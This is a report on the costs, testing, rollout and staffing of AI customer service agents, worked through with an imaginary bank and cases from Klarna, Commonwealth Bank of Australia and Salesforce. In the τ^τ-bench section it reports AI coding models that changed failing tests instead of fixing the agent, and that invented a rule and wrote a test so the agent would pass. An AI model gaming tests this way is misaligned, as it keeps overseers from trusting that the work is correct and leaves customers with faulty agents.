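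On their own, models don't come close to following such a rule. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju asked eight models to predict recorded human decisions, such as whether a lender approved a loan, and then to act on the prediction or escalate. They told each model how accurate predictions of that kind usually were. GPT-5-mini tended to act once that accuracy passed about 53%, while GPT-5-nano did so only above about 91%. A bank that switched from one to the other would see its escalation rate change sharply with the same instructions.

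When the researchers withheld the accuracy figures, the models overestimated their own accuracy in 66% of the cases compared. Stating the cost of an error and allowing more reasoning raised GPT-5-mini's share of correct decisions from 64.7% to 87.1%. Training another model to write out the calculation made its decisions almost perfect, but only when it was given the accuracy figure. Ordinary code can do that calculation, but the bank still needs a good estimate of p. Its own test results for each kind of contact are a better source than the model's estimate of its own accuracy.

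When the agent escalates a chat matters as much as why. In the Taobao experiment, the software escalated upset customers late, and those chats ended badly. Wang and colleagues found that representatives showed as much empathy in them as in other escalated chats, but asked fewer questions and offered fewer solutions. The software escalated problems beyond the agent's abilities much earlier, and service quality in those chats did not drop. A bank should therefore escalate at the first sign of irritation, such as a repeated question, and accept some unnecessary handovers, which cost $4 each on easy contacts.

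The bank must also decide who takes these contacts. Specialists who only supervise the agent might notice trouble sooner, but Wang and colleagues warn that these specialists would spend all day with frustrated customers and gradually lose touch with ordinary problems. Representatives who supervise the agent and also handle ordinary contacts stay in practice. Alibaba tried only this mixed arrangement, so there is no experimental comparison of the two.

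### One long text or enforced steps

A company usually gives an agent its whole procedure as one text and relies on the model to follow it. Alternatively, code can hold the procedure and show the model one step at a time. Balaji, Mishra and colleagues (2026) compared the two designs in *Beyond IVR*, using a test called JourneyBench. They work at Observe.AI, which sells contact centre software and uses the step-by-step design in its own product.

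The test has 703 simulated conversations in online retail, telecoms and loan applications. In a loan application, for example, the agent must check identity, credit, finances and risk, in that order, before deciding. In the step-by-step version, the model gets only the instructions and tools for the current step. Code then selects the next step based on each tool's result, so a "high risk" result can't lead to an approval.

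A conversation scores zero if it has a missing, extra or misplaced tool call. Otherwise, its score is the share of details, such as account numbers, that the agent entered correctly.

| Model | One text | Step by step |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.564 | 0.717 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.437 | 0.649 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.253 | 0.578 |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.252 | 0.330 |

GPT-4o mini with enforced steps did better than the larger GPT-4o given the whole procedure in one text. Enforcing the steps helped GPT-4o when something went wrong in the conversation. If the customer supplied everything and the tools worked, it scored 0.87 with either design. If a tool failed, it scored 0.51 with one text and 0.86 step by step. If the customer lacked a required detail, it scored 0.31 with one text and 0.53 step by step. With the whole procedure in one text, the model tended to carry on as though the missing step had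 succeeded. A vendor's demonstration in which everything works would not show this difference.

All four models are old, and current ones follow long instructions better, so the gap is probably smaller now. The simulated customers kept to the path the researchers had laid out. Real customers change the subject, and an agent held to a strict sequence of steps may handle them badly, though Balaji and colleagues did not test that.

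Vendors have moved in the same direction. The Decoder's *Salesforce executives signal declining trust in large language models* quotes Sanjna Parulekar, a senior marketing executive at Salesforce, as saying, "We all had more confidence in LLMs a year ago". She blamed the models' randomness and their tendency to ignore instructions. Morgan, in *Is Salesforce Losing Confidence in LLMs?*, reports that the company called this account an oversimplification. Salesforce's product now lets customers mix both designs. In Agent Script, its language for building agents, some instructions run as code without a model, and the model interprets the rest.

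### When AI builds the agent

Companies increasingly ask AI coding tools to find all these rules and write them down. In September 2026, Sierra and Princeton University published τ^τ-bench (pronounced "hyper-tau-bench"), which tests how well models build a customer service agent from scratch. Sierra's business is building such agents, so it has a commercial interest in a finding that the work is hard.

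The coding model gets what a newly hired developer would get, including a pile of company records such as handbooks, chat transcripts, spreadsheets, screenshots and recorded calls. It may also get a half-working earlier agent and a company system that sometimes malfunctions. In some tasks, a simulated client has requirements that aren't in any document and reveals them only when asked. The model has eight hours to build its agent and a limit on what each customer conversation may cost. The finished agent then serves simulated customers it has never seen.

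The best of six setups, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 working in Claude Code, built agents that passed an average of 23.9% of the test conversations over 53 tasks. Agents built by an expert working with a model passed 82.2%. This second figure is an upper limit because the expert had helped write the test and knew the rules that the models had to discover.

| | Airline | Retail | Telecom | Banking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
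| Best setup overall (Claude Opus 5) | 55.9% | 72.8% | 48.2% | 5.9% |
| Expert with a model | 82.3% | 84.0% | | 79.8% |

Banking was the hardest area because it had 2,969 separate facts, compared with 85 to 155 in each of the others. The models searched the records by keyword and hardly read them. In the largest banking tasks, they opened fewer than 80 of about 1,700 files. When asked to recommend a credit card, one of the finished agents replied that it had no verified list of the bank's cards.

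The models also rarely asked the client anything. One searched three times for a memo mentioned in the records, gave up and delivered the agent without the rule, although one question to the client would have produced the missing figure of $2,500. Agents whose builders asked no questions scored 0.16 on average, and those whose builders asked four or more scored 0.50. Better builders may ask more questions, so the questions may not explain the whole difference.

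Testing by the AI models that built the agents was no safeguard. In six runs, all with the same coding tool, the model changed a failing test instead of fixing the agent. In another case, the model made up a rule to fill a gap, wrote a test for that rule and adjusted the agent until the agent passed. A bank that uses AI to build its agent should have people who aren't building the agent write the tests, based on records of its own customer contacts.

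Structure also helped in a separate telecom trial, where Sierra added one line of advice to sort customers by what they want and review tool calls before they run. The score rose from 31% to 67%. Each setup tried every task only once, and the simulated customer never changed its mind, though real customers do. Newer models may do better. The bank's experienced representatives need to help write the agent's rules, because only they know part of the procedure.

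### Introducing the agent in stages

Before the agent speaks to a customer, a bank can test it on past transcripts. It gives the agent each transcript up to a certain point and compares the agent's next action with what the representative did. A mismatch isn't always an error, because there may be several good ways to handle a contact, and the representative may have been wrong. The transcripts also don't show how customers would have responded to a different action, so this method tests single steps and not whole conversations.

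Next, the agent can run alongside live contacts while the bank records its answers without sending them. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026), which draws on experience with medical AI, recommends this for high-risk uses. The trial costs little beyond the model's fees and exposes the agent to customers' current questions, including those nobody thought to test.

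The agent can then propose actions for a representative to approve. *Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows* (2026) describes a system that first recorded how representatives worked, then suggested each next step for them to accept or correct, and finally automated steps while leaving uncertain ones to people. The corrections served as new training examples. The share of suggestions that people accept is a useful measure, but busy people also accept bad suggestions. The bank can check for this by having a second representative decide a sample of the same cases without seeing the suggestions.

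An agent that is good enough for this stage may not be ready for the next. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent that succeeds 90% of the time but fails unpredictably can be a useful assistant when a person reviews its work, yet unacceptable when it works alone. They suggest requiring minimum scores for consistency and safety before an agent leaves the pilot.

At first, the agent should act alone on only a small share of contacts. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* describes a live system whose operators release each new version to 1% to 5% of contacts and watch errors, escalations, customer ratings and the share of contacts that need no representative. At the imaginary bank, 1% of easy contacts is 500 a month.

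The bank should write down in advance what will make it stop the agent, because errors are easy to explain away once they have happened. Some errors, such as showing one customer another's account, should stop the agent the first time they occur. For ordinary errors, the bank should set a limit. Suppose it can accept errors in 4% of address changes, and reviewers check the first 300. They would expect 12 errors, and the bank could set the limit at 20. An agent with a true error rate of 4% would reach that limit by chance only about 2% of the time, while an agent with an error rate of 8% would reach it more than 80% of the time. At five minutes per change, the review takes 25 hours and costs $1,000.

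Testing a new version on simulated customers can reduce how often real customers meet a bad one. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) reports that, across four released versions of a company's service agents, scores from simulated conversations closely tracked scores from real ones. Four versions is a small sample, and automatic graders produced both sets of scores. In a live comparison, replacing an agent with a newer one raised the self-service rate by 8.82 percentage points. The self-service rate is close to containment, so it doesn't show how many more problems the newer agent solved.

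Every later change of model, instructions or policy requires new testing. The operators of the live system run their full set of tests before any change of model and keep separate reference scores for each model. The bank should also return the agent to a small share of contacts each time. When the policy changes, the bank has to update the answer key. If it raises its refund limit from $50 to $75 but keeps the old tests, a correct agent will fail them, and somebody in a hurry may wrongly change the agent to pass.

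## Calculating the cost of a resolved contact

A bank can compare costs for each type of contact to decide what its AI agent may do alone. To work out whether the agent saves money overall, the bank also has to count what it spends on contacts that the agent tries but can't finish, and on engineers and reviewers, whose cost hardly changes with the number of contacts.

### An hour of a representative's time

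The median US customer service representative earned $21.53 an hour in May 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. In business support services, the industry that includes call centre outsourcers, the median was $17.68. Benefits such as paid leave made up 30.0% of private employers' spending on compensation in June 2026, according to the Bureau's *Employer Costs for Employee Compensation* (2026). Wages are the other 70%, so an hour of the median representative's time costs about $30.76 ($21.53 / 0.7). For part-time staff, benefits are 20.0% of compensation, and the hour costs about $26.91.

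Estimates of what it costs to replace a representative vary widely. Enterprise Connect (2026) reports $20,000 from Verint, which sells contact centre software, and up to $46,000 from a firm called Insignia, which is more than the median representative earns in a year. An older estimate from McKinsey is $10,000 to $20,000 for recruiting, training and lost productivity.

The upper end of McKinsey's range is believable for a bank, because training in finance can last several months. Three months of a recruit's time at $30.76 an hour comes to about $16,000. But payroll already includes those wages, so a bank that adds the full replacement cost to it counts them twice.

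Enterprise Connect calculates that turnover costs a centre with 1,000 representatives about $6.2 million a year. CXM's *31% of Contact Centre Agents Plan to Quit Within Six Months* gives the same total for a turnover rate of 31%. That rate matches the share of agents who said they planned to leave, not the share who left. Insignia puts average turnover higher, at 40% to 45%. Even at 31%, turnover costs about $6,200 a year per representative, or $3 an hour.

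At the lower rate, the imaginary bank's $40 an hour covers $30.76 in wages and benefits and about $3 for turnover. A little over $6 remains for supervisors, premises and software. Software is the smallest of these costs, as a seat in Fin's helpdesk program starts at $29 a month, or less than $0.20 an hour.

### What outsourcers charge

Outsourcers usually quote an hourly rate that includes supervision and their own margin. *Call Center Outsourcing Cost Comparison for 2027* (Grigalashvili, 2026) gives typical rates from an industry index. Grigalashvili writes for Helpware, an outsourcer. The table applies these rates to the bank's two kinds of contact.

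| Location | Hourly rate | Easy contact (6 minutes) | Hard contact (12 minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philippines | $8–$15 | $0.80–$1.50 | $1.60–$3.00 |
| Parts of Latin America and the Caribbean | $11–$20 | $1.10–$2.00 | $2.20–$4.00 |
| Poland | $18–$32 | $1.80–$3.20 | $3.60–$6.40 |
| United States | $28–$42 | $2.80–$4.20 | $5.60–$8.40 |
| The imaginary bank's own staff | $40 | $4.00 | $8.00 |

*How Much Do Call Centers in the Philippines Charge?* (Ellspermann, 2026) gives similar ranges of $8 to $18 for the Philippines and $25 to $45 for the United States. Ellspermann advises companies on outsourcing to the Philippines, so he also has a commercial interest in it.

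The accounts of Concentrix, one of the largest outsourcers, provide a rough check on the quoted rates. Its revenue for the 2025 financial year was $9.83 billion, according to *Concentrix Incurs $1.523B Goodwill Impairment*, a news summary on the site Rallies. Morningstar's *Concentrix Corp* lists 455,000 employees, so revenue per employee is about $21,600 a year, or a little over $10 per paid hour. Concentrix must charge more than that per billed hour, because its workforce includes managers and other staff whose time it doesn't bill. The Philippines brings in more of its revenue than any other country, so the quoted rates look realistic.

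A low price per contact can mislead. Clark notes in *Will AI Cost More Than Offshore Human Agents in Customer Service?* that offshore figures below $3 often leave out management, training, quality checks and turnover, and may cover only simple work. A company that outsources also keeps some of its own staff to manage the outsourcer and handle the contacts it sends back.

### What vendors charge for an AI agent

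Vendors charge by the conversation, the resolution or the action. Salesforce first charged $2 per conversation, whatever the result, and in May 2025 added a price of $0.10 per action, such as updating a customer's record (Salesforce, 2025). According to Salesforce's *Agentforce Pricing*, telling a customer where an order is takes two actions and costs $0.20. A disputed payment would cost much more. The average τ-Banking task takes 9.5 tool calls, which would cost $0.95 if each counted as an action.

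Salesforce also sells a ready-made agent, Help Agent, for $2 per resolution. Salesforce says it doesn't charge if the customer asks for a person or leaves unhappy.

Fin, formerly called Intercom, charges $0.99 per outcome. In 2023 it charged only if the customer confirmed that the answer had solved the problem, according to Stripe's *Intercom on the evolution of value-based pricing for AI agents like Fin*. The same price now also applies when the customer just leaves after an answer, and when the agent completes a procedure that the company has set up to end with a handover to a representative, according to Fin's *Get the #1 AI Agent*. A bank that has the agent collect the facts of a dispute and then hand over would pay $0.99 and still need the representative. Salesforce (2026), which owns Help Agent, bought Fin in September 2026.

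Zendesk charges $1.50 per automated resolution, according to *Zendesk Add-Ons*, its listing on AWS Marketplace, Amazon's software store. Sierra negotiates its prices. Asplund, in *Sierra vs Decagon*, a profile from the research firm Sacra, estimates that Sierra charges about $1.50 per resolution, roughly a tenth of what a person costs. That would put a human contact at about $15, twice ContactBabel's average for a phone call, so the comparison overstates the savings from using an AI agent.

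A buyer who pays per resolution isn't charged for failed attempts, but can still be charged for conversations wrongly marked as resolved. The company that posted on Intercom's forum found that only 7 of its 16 "resolved" conversations had solved the customer's problem. At $0.99 each, the 16 would cost $15.84, or $2.26 per problem solved. In *Salesforce takes a run at outcome-based Help Agent pricing*, Constellation Research expects vendors and buyers to haggle over what counts as a resolution.

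A vendor's definitions can change during a contract. Since May 2026, for example, Zendesk (2026) has separated contained resolutions, in which the agent handled a request without a representative, from verified ones, in which a language model also judged the request satisfactorily resolved. It bills only for verified resolutions but counts both kinds in its dashboard's automation rate. Suppose 300 of 1,000 conversations are verified and another 150 contained. The dashboard rate would have risen from 30% to 45% with no change in what the agent did. A manager who multiplied the new rate by $1.50 would overestimate the bill by half.

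Zendesk is now moving customers to tiered pricing that also takes partly automated tickets into account. Customers have to ask its sales staff for the prices, and Zendesk promises 30 days' notice before it moves an account. A bank's contract should fix the price and the definition of a resolution for the whole term.

### The other costs of an AI agent

**Model usage.** Vendors that charge per resolution pay for the language model themselves, while a bank that builds its own agent pays the model provider for every token. On τ³-Banking, the three cheapest models listed by Artificial Analysis each cost less than half a cent per task, but none of them is among the three highest-scoring.

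A phone agent costs more than a chat agent because it needs a phone line and software that processes speech. In Salesforce's example of a call to change a reservation, the agent takes four actions and uses 120 credits, or 30 per action instead of the usual 20. Salesforce gives the cost per call as $0.15, but its monthly total of $180 for 300 calls works out to $0.60 per call, four times as much. Fin quotes a price for its voice agent only on request.

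**Integration and upkeep.** Fin advertises that a company can set up its agent in under an hour, with no integration fee. That may be true of an agent that answers questions from help pages. But an agent that pays provisional credit needs secure connections to the bank's accounts, rules enforced in code, and someone to update its documents whenever a product or policy changes.

**Monitoring.** Fin's monitoring software starts at $99 a month. Having people read the conversations costs far more. A reviewer who spends five minutes on each of 1,500 conversations needs 125 hours, which costs the bank $5,000.

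The imaginary bank's fixed cost of $40,000 a month might consist of $25,000 for two engineers, $6,400 for one person who maintains the documents, $5,000 for reviewers and $3,600 for test runs and software. The bank would pay nearly all of this whether the agent handled 50,000 contacts or 150,000.

### The saving per contact

Without an AI agent, representatives handle every contact. With one, the bank saves a representative's time on the contacts that the agent closes. It pays for the agent on every contact the agent attempts, and each escalation takes the representative a little longer than if the customer had reached a person directly. The bank also bears the agent's extra errors and its fixed costs. The average saving per contact is therefore

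s·h − a − (1 − s)·t − s·x·L − F/N

| Symbol | Meaning | The bank's figure |
|---|---|---|
| s | Share of contacts that the agent closes | 0.5 |
| h | Representative's cost for those contacts | $4 |
| a | AI cost per contact attempted | $0.80 |
| t | Extra cost of each escalation | $0.50 |
| x | Agent's error rate minus the representatives' | 2% |
| L | Loss per error | $30 |
| F | Fixed monthly cost | $40,000 |
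| N | Contacts a month | 100,000 |

The agent tries all 100,000 contacts, closes the 50,000 easy ones and passes on the hard ones. In the order of the formula, the sum is

$2.00 − $0.80 − $0.25 − $0.30 − $0.40 = $0.25

This is $25,000 a month, or about 4% of the $600,000 the bank now spends. If connecting the agent to the bank's systems had cost $300,000 at the start, the saving would take a year to cover it. The bank benefits only if it uses the saved hours to reduce its payroll or do other useful work.

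A manager making a quick calculation might take the bank's average cost of $6 per contact, assume that the agent removes half of it and subtract the $0.80, which leaves a saving of $2.20. This is $1.95 too high. More than half of the excess comes from using the $6 average, because the agent closes the cheaper contacts. Each of those saves $4, and the contacts left to the representatives cost $8 on average. The rest comes from leaving out escalations ($0.25), errors ($0.30) and fixed costs ($0.40).

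If an outsourcer already handles the easy contacts for $2 each, the agent saves only $1.00 per contact before its own costs. The bank then loses $0.75 per contact, or $75,000 a month. At the Philippine rates in the table above, it would lose between $1.00 and $1.35 per contact.

Every contact the agent can't finish costs the bank $1.30, which is $0.80 for the agent and $0.50 for the handover. If the bank could recognise hard contacts at the start and send them straight to representatives, it would avoid this cost 50,000 times a month, raising the monthly saving from $25,000 to $90,000. No bank can sort contacts perfectly, because many customers don't reveal the hard part in their first message, but improving the sorting could still be worth more than a better model.

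### Which inputs matter most

The table makes each input 10% worse, one at a time, and then gives the value at which the saving falls to zero.

| Input | The bank's figure | Saving if 10% worse | No saving at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representative's cost for closed contacts | $4 | $0.05 | $3.50 |
| Share closed | 50% | $0.06 | 43.6% |
| AI cost per contact | $0.80 | $0.17 | $1.05 |
| Contacts a month | 100,000 | $0.21 | About 61,500 |
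| Fixed monthly cost | $40,000 | $0.21 | $65,000 |
| Extra error rate | 2% | $0.22 | 3.7% |
| Loss per error | $30 | $0.22 | $55 |
| Extra cost of an escalation | $0.50 | $0.23 | $1.00 |

The representative's cost and the share of contacts the agent closes have by far the largest effect. If one in ten customers with an easy contact insisted on a person after trying the agent, that share would drop to 45%, and four fifths of the saving would disappear. The bank should therefore check a vendor's promise of a 50% resolution rate against its own records before budgeting for it.

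A bank usually knows its labour cost to within a few per cent, but the cost of errors is much harder to estimate. A review of 300 contacts can't rule out an extra error rate of 5% instead of 2%, which would turn the saving into a loss of $0.20 per contact. Even at 2%, if occasional fraud raised the average loss per error to $80, the bank would lose $0.25 per contact.

The $0.50 for an escalation pays for 45 seconds of a representative's time, enough to read a summary. If escalated contacts took 19.1% longer, as they did on Taobao when the AI agent couldn't solve the problem, each would cost about $1.53 more, and the bank would lose $0.26 per contact. Part of Taobao's extra time was probably the AI agent's share of the chat, so this estimate is pessimistic.

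An escalation can also save money. If the agent checks the customer's identity, finds the payment and writes a good summary, the representative may finish sooner than without it. If each escalation saved 45 seconds instead of adding 45, the bank's saving would triple to $0.75. Clark quotes Michael Moran, technology chief at NQX, who says the real savings come when AI assists representatives and that costs "skyrocket" when it acts with great independence. Assist tools are cheap enough to make this plausible. Fin's costs $35 per user a month, and saving 53 minutes of a representative's time at $40 an hour would cover that.

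Vendors' prices affect the result as much as any other input. In the next table, the bank's other figures are unchanged, and the vendor's charge is assumed to be the bank's only cost per contact.

| Price | Monthly charge | Monthly saving |
|---|---|---|
| $0.10 per action, four actions per contact | $40,000 | $65,000 |
| $0.99 per outcome, escalations free | $49,500 | $55,500 |
| $1.50 per resolution | $75,000 | $30,000 |
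| $0.99 per outcome, every escalation billed as a completed procedure | $99,000 | $6,000 |
| $2 per resolution | $100,000 | $5,000 |
| $2 per conversation | $200,000 | −$95,000 |

These are list prices for chat, and a bank with 100,000 contacts a month could probably negotiate lower ones. The two rows at $0.99 differ by $49,500 a month because of one clause about handovers. With Salesforce, the bank would also have to choose between paying per action and paying per conversation, since one account can't use both.

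### Gartner's forecast for 2030

Gartner (2026) predicted in January that generative AI would cost over $3 per resolution by 2030, more than many offshore representatives in consumer service. It published no calculation but gave three reasons: data centres are becoming more expensive, AI vendors will have to stop subsidising their prices and make a profit, and companies are giving agents more complex work, which uses more tokens and needs expensive staff. Its analyst Patrick Quinlan said that "full automation will be prohibitively expensive for most organizations".

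Its analyst Emily Potosky told CX Dive that companies used to replace expensive people with cheaper technology and are now doing the reverse. She said she didn't know whether it would pay off.

Including fixed costs, the imaginary bank's agent costs $1.20 per contact, or $2.40 per contact it closes. Escalations and errors bring the total to $3.50, against $4 for a representative. A US company can therefore save money even with an agent that costs more than $3 per resolution. But a company that pays a Philippine outsourcer $0.80 to $1.50 per easy contact would already pay as much or more for an agent at today's prices of $0.99 to $2 per resolution.

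One of several objections in Clark's article comes from Matt Nalley, sales operations director at the outsourcer Magellan Solutions USA, who argues that AI will almost always be cheaper for simple, repeatable contacts. His company supplies human staff, so he has little reason to exaggerate AI's advantage. Whether he is right depends on how the vendor charges. Salesforce's $0.20 for an order enquiry is far below the cheapest offshore rate for a six-minute contact, but its $2 per resolution is above it.

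Alasdair Miller of Sabio Group, in Customer Service Manager's *Gartner’s AI Cost Prediction Is Wrong*, blames the way vendors charge, because a vendor that earns more when its client uses more has no reason to limit usage. Sabio has a contract with a telecoms company that pays a fee per completed interaction, with a bonus when the customer doesn't have to come back. Miller is advertising his own company's contracts, but the bonus is a good idea because it rewards the vendor for solving the problem, not just for ending the conversation.

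Such contracts don't make the computing cheaper. The vendor pays for the failed attempts and has to recover the cost from the successful ones. Peter Chittum, the editor of Salesforce Ben, a news site for Salesforce users, writes that pricing by the resolution works for Salesforce only if token costs stay low and the agent succeeds often. If Gartner is right about computing costs, the price per resolution will rise. Outcome-based pricing is also still unusual. Futurum Group's *Salesforce’s Agentforce Help Agent Bets on Pay-Per-Resolution, Will Enterprises Trust the Model?* found that 18.7% of enterprises used it, in a survey of 830 software decision makers in the first half of 2026.

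The model cost of a contact depends on the price of a token and the number of tokens used. If the price halves while usage triples, that cost rises by half. Paul DeMott, technology chief at Helium SEO, told Clark that customers' problems cost more than simple queries because they take many turns and a lot of background text. The banking tests don't show whether better agents need more tokens, though GPT-5.5 solved more tasks than GPT-5.2 with fewer than half as many searches. Fin has kept its price at $0.99 since 2023, through several generations of models, so changes in model costs have not yet affected what its customers pay.

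If model usage made up $0.10 of the imaginary bank's $0.80 cost per contact, it could rise to $0.35 before the saving disappeared. Vendors' margins and engineers' salaries are larger parts of the cost, and cheaper tokens would not reduce them.

Gartner also expects that by 2028, laws guaranteeing access to a person will increase the number of contacts that representatives handle by 30%. At the imaginary bank, that would move 15,000 easy contacts a month from the AI agent to people. Even if those customers bypassed the agent and the bank paid nothing for it on their contacts, the saving of $25,000 a month would become a loss of $14,000.

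### Effects outside the formula

The formula assumes that the same contacts arrive with or without the agent, and that the only thing that changes is who answers them.

**Service at all hours.** Keeping one representative on duty from 10 pm to 6 am every night costs the bank $9,600 a month, however few customers get in touch. If 600 easy contacts arrive in those hours, each costs $16, and the AI agent could answer all of them for $480. The bank saves the $9,600 only if it can do without the representative, and a customer reporting a stolen card at 3 am may need one. A bank with no night staff would spend a little more if it added the AI agent, but it would give better service, and some of the night contacts would otherwise have come during the day.

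When help is quick, customers may contact the bank about things they used to work out for themselves or ignore. Suppose the agent attracts 10,000 extra easy contacts a month and closes them all. Each costs $1.40, made up of $0.80 for the agent and $0.60 in expected error losses, so together they use up $14,000 of the $25,000 saving. If half of the extra contacts were hard and went to representatives, the extra contacts would cost $53,500, and the bank would spend more than before it had an agent.

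Extra contacts reduce the fixed cost per contact, so the saving per contact in the formula seems to grow while the bank's total spending rises. So the bank should also compare its total monthly spending before and after introducing the AI agent. Some of the extra contacts will be worth paying for, such as when a customer asks about a strange payment on the day it appears instead of two months later.

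**Sales and lost customers.** Gidi Adlersberg of AudioCodes, which sells voice technology to contact centres, told Clark that cost per resolution is too narrow a measure because a customer whose problem is solved quickly may buy something else. He gave no figures. CX Dive reports that Kinsta, a web hosting company, is hiring more representatives because its customers value being able to reach a person when they have broken a website and don't know how.

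Small effects of this kind could outweigh everything in the formula. If a lost customer costs the bank $500 in profit, losing one extra customer for every 1,000 contacts that the agent closes would cost $25,000 a month, which is the entire saving. Winning one extra customer per 1,000 would double the saving. Either effect would be hard to detect. If representatives served a randomly chosen comparison group of 2,500 customers a month, that group would on average lose only two or three fewer customers than a group of the same size served by the agent, and chance alone could produce a larger difference.

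## Choosing how many people to keep

An AI agent saves a company little unless the company employs fewer representatives or gives them other useful work. The share of representatives a company can spare is usually smaller than the share of contacts the AI agent handles, because AI agents take the short contacts and leave the long ones to people.

### From contacts to hours

The share of working hours that an AI agent removes is

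share of contacts closed × (average minutes of those contacts / average minutes of all contacts)

If the imaginary bank's agent closed every easy contact, it would remove 50% × 6/9, or a third of the hours (5,000 of 15,000).

If a full-time representative works 150 paid hours a month, about 35 a week, the bank needs 100 of them today. A manager who halved the team because the agent had halved the contacts would keep 50 people. They could work 7,500 hours a month, but the remaining work would take 10,000, so a quarter of the hard contacts, 12,500 a month, would go unanswered.

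Even 67 people would be too few, because the agent also creates work. Each row of the table adds to the one above it.

| | Hours a month | Representatives |
|---|---|---|
| Before the AI agent | 15,000 | 100 |
| Agent closes every easy contact | 10,000 | 67 |
| Each escalated contact takes 45 seconds longer | 10,625 | 71 |
| One in ten customers with an easy contact insists on a person | 11,188 | 75 |
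| Representatives spend 15 minutes correcting each of 900 extra errors | 11,413 | 76 |

In the last row the agent still closes 45% of contacts, but the bank needs only 24% fewer people.

### Peaks and outages

Monthly averages don't show how busy the busiest hours are. For those hours, queueing theory has a rule of thumb called the square-root staffing rule. If the work that arrives in an hour would keep A people busy, a contact centre needs about A + √A people on duty to answer roughly four in five callers immediately.

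Suppose the bank's busiest hour brings 36 hours of work, 12 of them easy. Without the agent, the bank needs 36 + 6 = 42 people on duty. If the agent handles the easy work, 24 hours remain and the bank needs about 29 people. The work falls by 33% but the team by only 31%, because a small team needs proportionally more spare people than a large one.

An outage would do much more damage. If the AI agent stopped working in that busiest hour, 36 hours of work would reach 29 people, and the backlog would grow by 7 hours of work every hour. After a two-hour outage, the five spare people would need nearly three hours to clear the 14 hours of work that had built up. A fault at the bank, such as a batch of salary payments that fails overnight, could have a similar effect, because the agent would escalate thousands of contacts it couldn't solve.

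### Harder work and lost experience

Representatives at the bank now spend a third of their time on balance questions and card activations. With those gone, every contact would be a dispute, a bereavement or something equally demanding. If fatigue made hard contacts take 10% longer, the bank would need seven more people. Recruits would also have no simple contacts to practise on.

The bank could shrink its team without laying anyone off. At the 30% annual turnover that ContactBabel found, a team of 100 would fall to 76 within a year if the bank stopped replacing people who left. But it can't choose who leaves, and other employers may most want the people who know the dispute rules best.

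Rehiring is slow but can look cheap. A representative costs the bank $6,000 a month, and three months of training for a replacement costs about $16,000. The bank therefore saves on payroll if it leaves a position empty for more than about three months, even if it then has to hire again. In a budget that tracks only payroll, cutting too many representatives will look like a success, even though customers wait longer and the remaining representatives take on the extra work.

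### Klarna

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, is the best-known example of replacing service staff with AI. In February 2024 it announced that its chatbot, built with OpenAI, was doing the work of 700 full-time workers and handling two thirds of its customer service chats (Fortune, 2024). Klarna expected this to improve its profit by $40 million, or about $57,000 per job. Over a 2,000-hour year, that is $29 an hour, which is near the bottom of the US outsourcing range and about twice the top Philippine rate. The estimate is therefore plausible only if Klarna paid its outsourcers rich-country rates or counted other gains.

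Klarna still used "the few thousand human agents" of its outsourcers in May 2025, according to The Star's *Klarna rethinks AI cost-cutting plan with call for real people* (2025), a Bloomberg report. If that means at least 2,000 people, the chatbot had taken over at most about a quarter of the work, although it handled two thirds of the chats. The comparison is rough because the figures are more than a year apart and the outsourcers may also have answered calls and emails.

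In the same interview, Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said the company had put too much weight on cost and that the result was "lower quality". Klarna had made only a small change, though many people took his comments as a retreat from AI. It had started a pilot with two representatives who worked remotely and chose their own hours. Siemiatkowski hoped such workers would eventually replace the outsourced representatives, and he still expected Klarna's total workforce to fall from 3,000 to about 2,500 within a year. A spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that Klarna was still not replacing employees who left, apart from hiring these freelance representatives.

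Klarna later raised its estimate of the chatbot's work from the equivalent of 700 full-time workers to 853 and said that customers were as satisfied with it as with a person. CX Dive contrasts this with the view of Leggett, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, who called Klarna almost "the poster child for bad AI deployment" and said customers had complained about generic answers and a chatbot that couldn't handle complicated questions. Both accounts could be true if most customers ask simple questions and the few with difficult ones get poor service. No outside body has published a check of Klarna's figures for jobs or satisfaction.

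It is also unclear who lost work. CX Dive writes that Klarna laid off representatives who knew the company well. According to another CX Dive article, Siemiatkowski has said that Klarna laid nobody off and only used fewer outsourced representatives. The two accounts may differ only in whose employees they count, since an outsourced representative can lose a job without appearing in Klarna's figures.

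By February 2026 Klarna was recruiting its own customers as part-time representatives. Siemiatkowski said satisfaction scores were "through the roof" but gave no numbers (Mitchell 2026, *Klarna Recruits Its Own Customers as Service Reps*). He now wants AI to give basic service and a person to help anyone who asks for one, and he expects Klarna to have fewer than 2,000 employees by 2030.

Klarna's accounts are firmer evidence, though they don't isolate customer service. Klarna (2026) reported that by the end of 2025 its headcount had fallen by 49% since late 2022, while revenue had risen by 104%. Those figures cover the whole company, and the headcount excludes outsourcers' staff. Klarna's results for the second quarter of 2026 show that it spent $58 million on customer service and operations, up 14% from $51 million a year earlier. Its cost per purchase probably still fell, because the company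 was growing quickly.

### Commonwealth Bank of Australia

In July 2025, Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing a voice bot to answer calls, but it reversed the cuts within weeks. The bank said that the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union, which represents bank employees, disputed this, saying that calls were rising and that managers were offering overtime and having team leaders answer phones.

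The union took the dispute to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal. In August the bank apologised, said it had not properly considered all the relevant factors and conceded that the jobs were not redundant. It let the 45 employees choose between staying in their jobs, moving to another post and leaving.

The cut seems to have been too large, judging by the bank's own figure of 2,000 fewer calls a week. At ContactBabel's US average of 423 seconds per call, those calls contain 235 hours of talk. Representatives talk for about half their paid time, so the calls would take roughly 470 paid hours, or the work of 12 people on a 38-hour week. Even if the bank's calls were twice as long as the US average, the reduction would account for about 25 jobs.

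This case is better established than Klarna's because the bank itself admitted the mistake. Its employees also had a union and access to a tribunal. Outsourced representatives often have neither, so a similar mistake at an outsourcer could go uncontested.

### Salesforce and Uber

In 2025 Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, said that the company had cut its support staff from about 9,000 to about 5,000, according to CX Dive. He credited AI agents, which had handled millions of conversations. Salesforce also said that it had moved hundreds of support employees to other departments, so the cut doesn't equal 4,000 layoffs. The figures come from Benioff, whose company sells the software he credited. If they are right, the 44% cut shows that a company with a well-documented product and technically skilled customers can reduce its staff much further than the imaginary bank.

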